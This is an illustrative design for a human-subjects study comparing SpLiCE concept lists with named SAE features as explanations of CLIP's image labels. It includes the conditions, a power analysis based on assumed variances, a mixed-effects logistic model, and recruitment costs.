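The following example design uses assumed variances to illustrate how a study could compare SpLiCE's lists with lists of named SAE features from Discover-then-Name. Both methods would decompose embeddings from the same version of CLIP.

**Hypothesis.** People predict CLIP's labels more accurately from SpLiCE's lists than from the SAE lists. The smallest difference of interest is 10 percentage points.

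The researchers randomly draw 120 ImageNet photographs, 60 that CLIP labels correctly and 60 for which the correct class scores second. Participants see each photograph with six concepts and the names of CLIP's two highest-scoring classes, and choose the class they think CLIP picked. Guessing and always choosing the correct class therefore both give 50% accuracy. The researchers tell participants that CLIP is wrong about half of these photographs. If a concept word appears in either class name, the researchers replace it with the next concept on the list.

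**Conditions.** In the main group, 60 people each judge 40 different photographs in random order, half with SpLiCE's list and half with the SAE list. The researchers divide the photographs into three sets of 40 and prepare two versions of each set, with the methods swapped. Ten people complete each of the six versions, so every photograph gets ten answers with each method. There are also two control groups of 60 people, one that sees no lists and one that sees lists from other photographs. The control groups are made up of different people because mismatched lists could teach participants to ignore the good ones.

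**Sample size.** Suppose that the difference in accuracy between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.10 between people and 0.25 between photographs. With accuracy near 60%, a single answer has a variance of about 0.24, and each method gets 1,200 answers. The variance of the estimated difference is

0.10²/60 + 0.25²/120 + 2 × 0.24/1,200 = 0.0011,

which gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points and about 86% power to detect a 10-point difference. If 120 people gave the same 2,400 answers about only 20 photographs, power would fall to about 38%. A pilot study should check the assumed variances before the researchers fix the final numbers.

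**Primary measure and analysis.** The primary measure is the share of answers that match the label from CLIP's original embedding. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i predicts the label of photograph j, the model is

log(Pᵢⱼ / (1 − Pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + (β₁ + aᵢ + bⱼ)xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is ½ for SpLiCE and −½ for the SAE. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ allow for better participants and easier photographs, while aᵢ and bⱼ let the difference between the methods vary. The researchers test whether β₁ is zero, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and report the difference in percentage points with a 95% interval.

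Comparisons with the control groups are secondary, but they affect the conclusion. If SpLiCE beats the SAE but people do equally well without a list, neither explanation helped. The researchers also report accuracy separately for CLIP's right and wrong labels, because a list that merely describes the photograph would raise accuracy on the right labels and lower it on the wrong ones.

Before recruiting, the researchers pre-register this plan and obtain ethics review. The plan excludes only people who fail either of two attention checks. If 15% fail, the researchers need to recruit about 212 people to keep 180. Paying all 212 people $16 an hour for 15 minutes each costs about $850.
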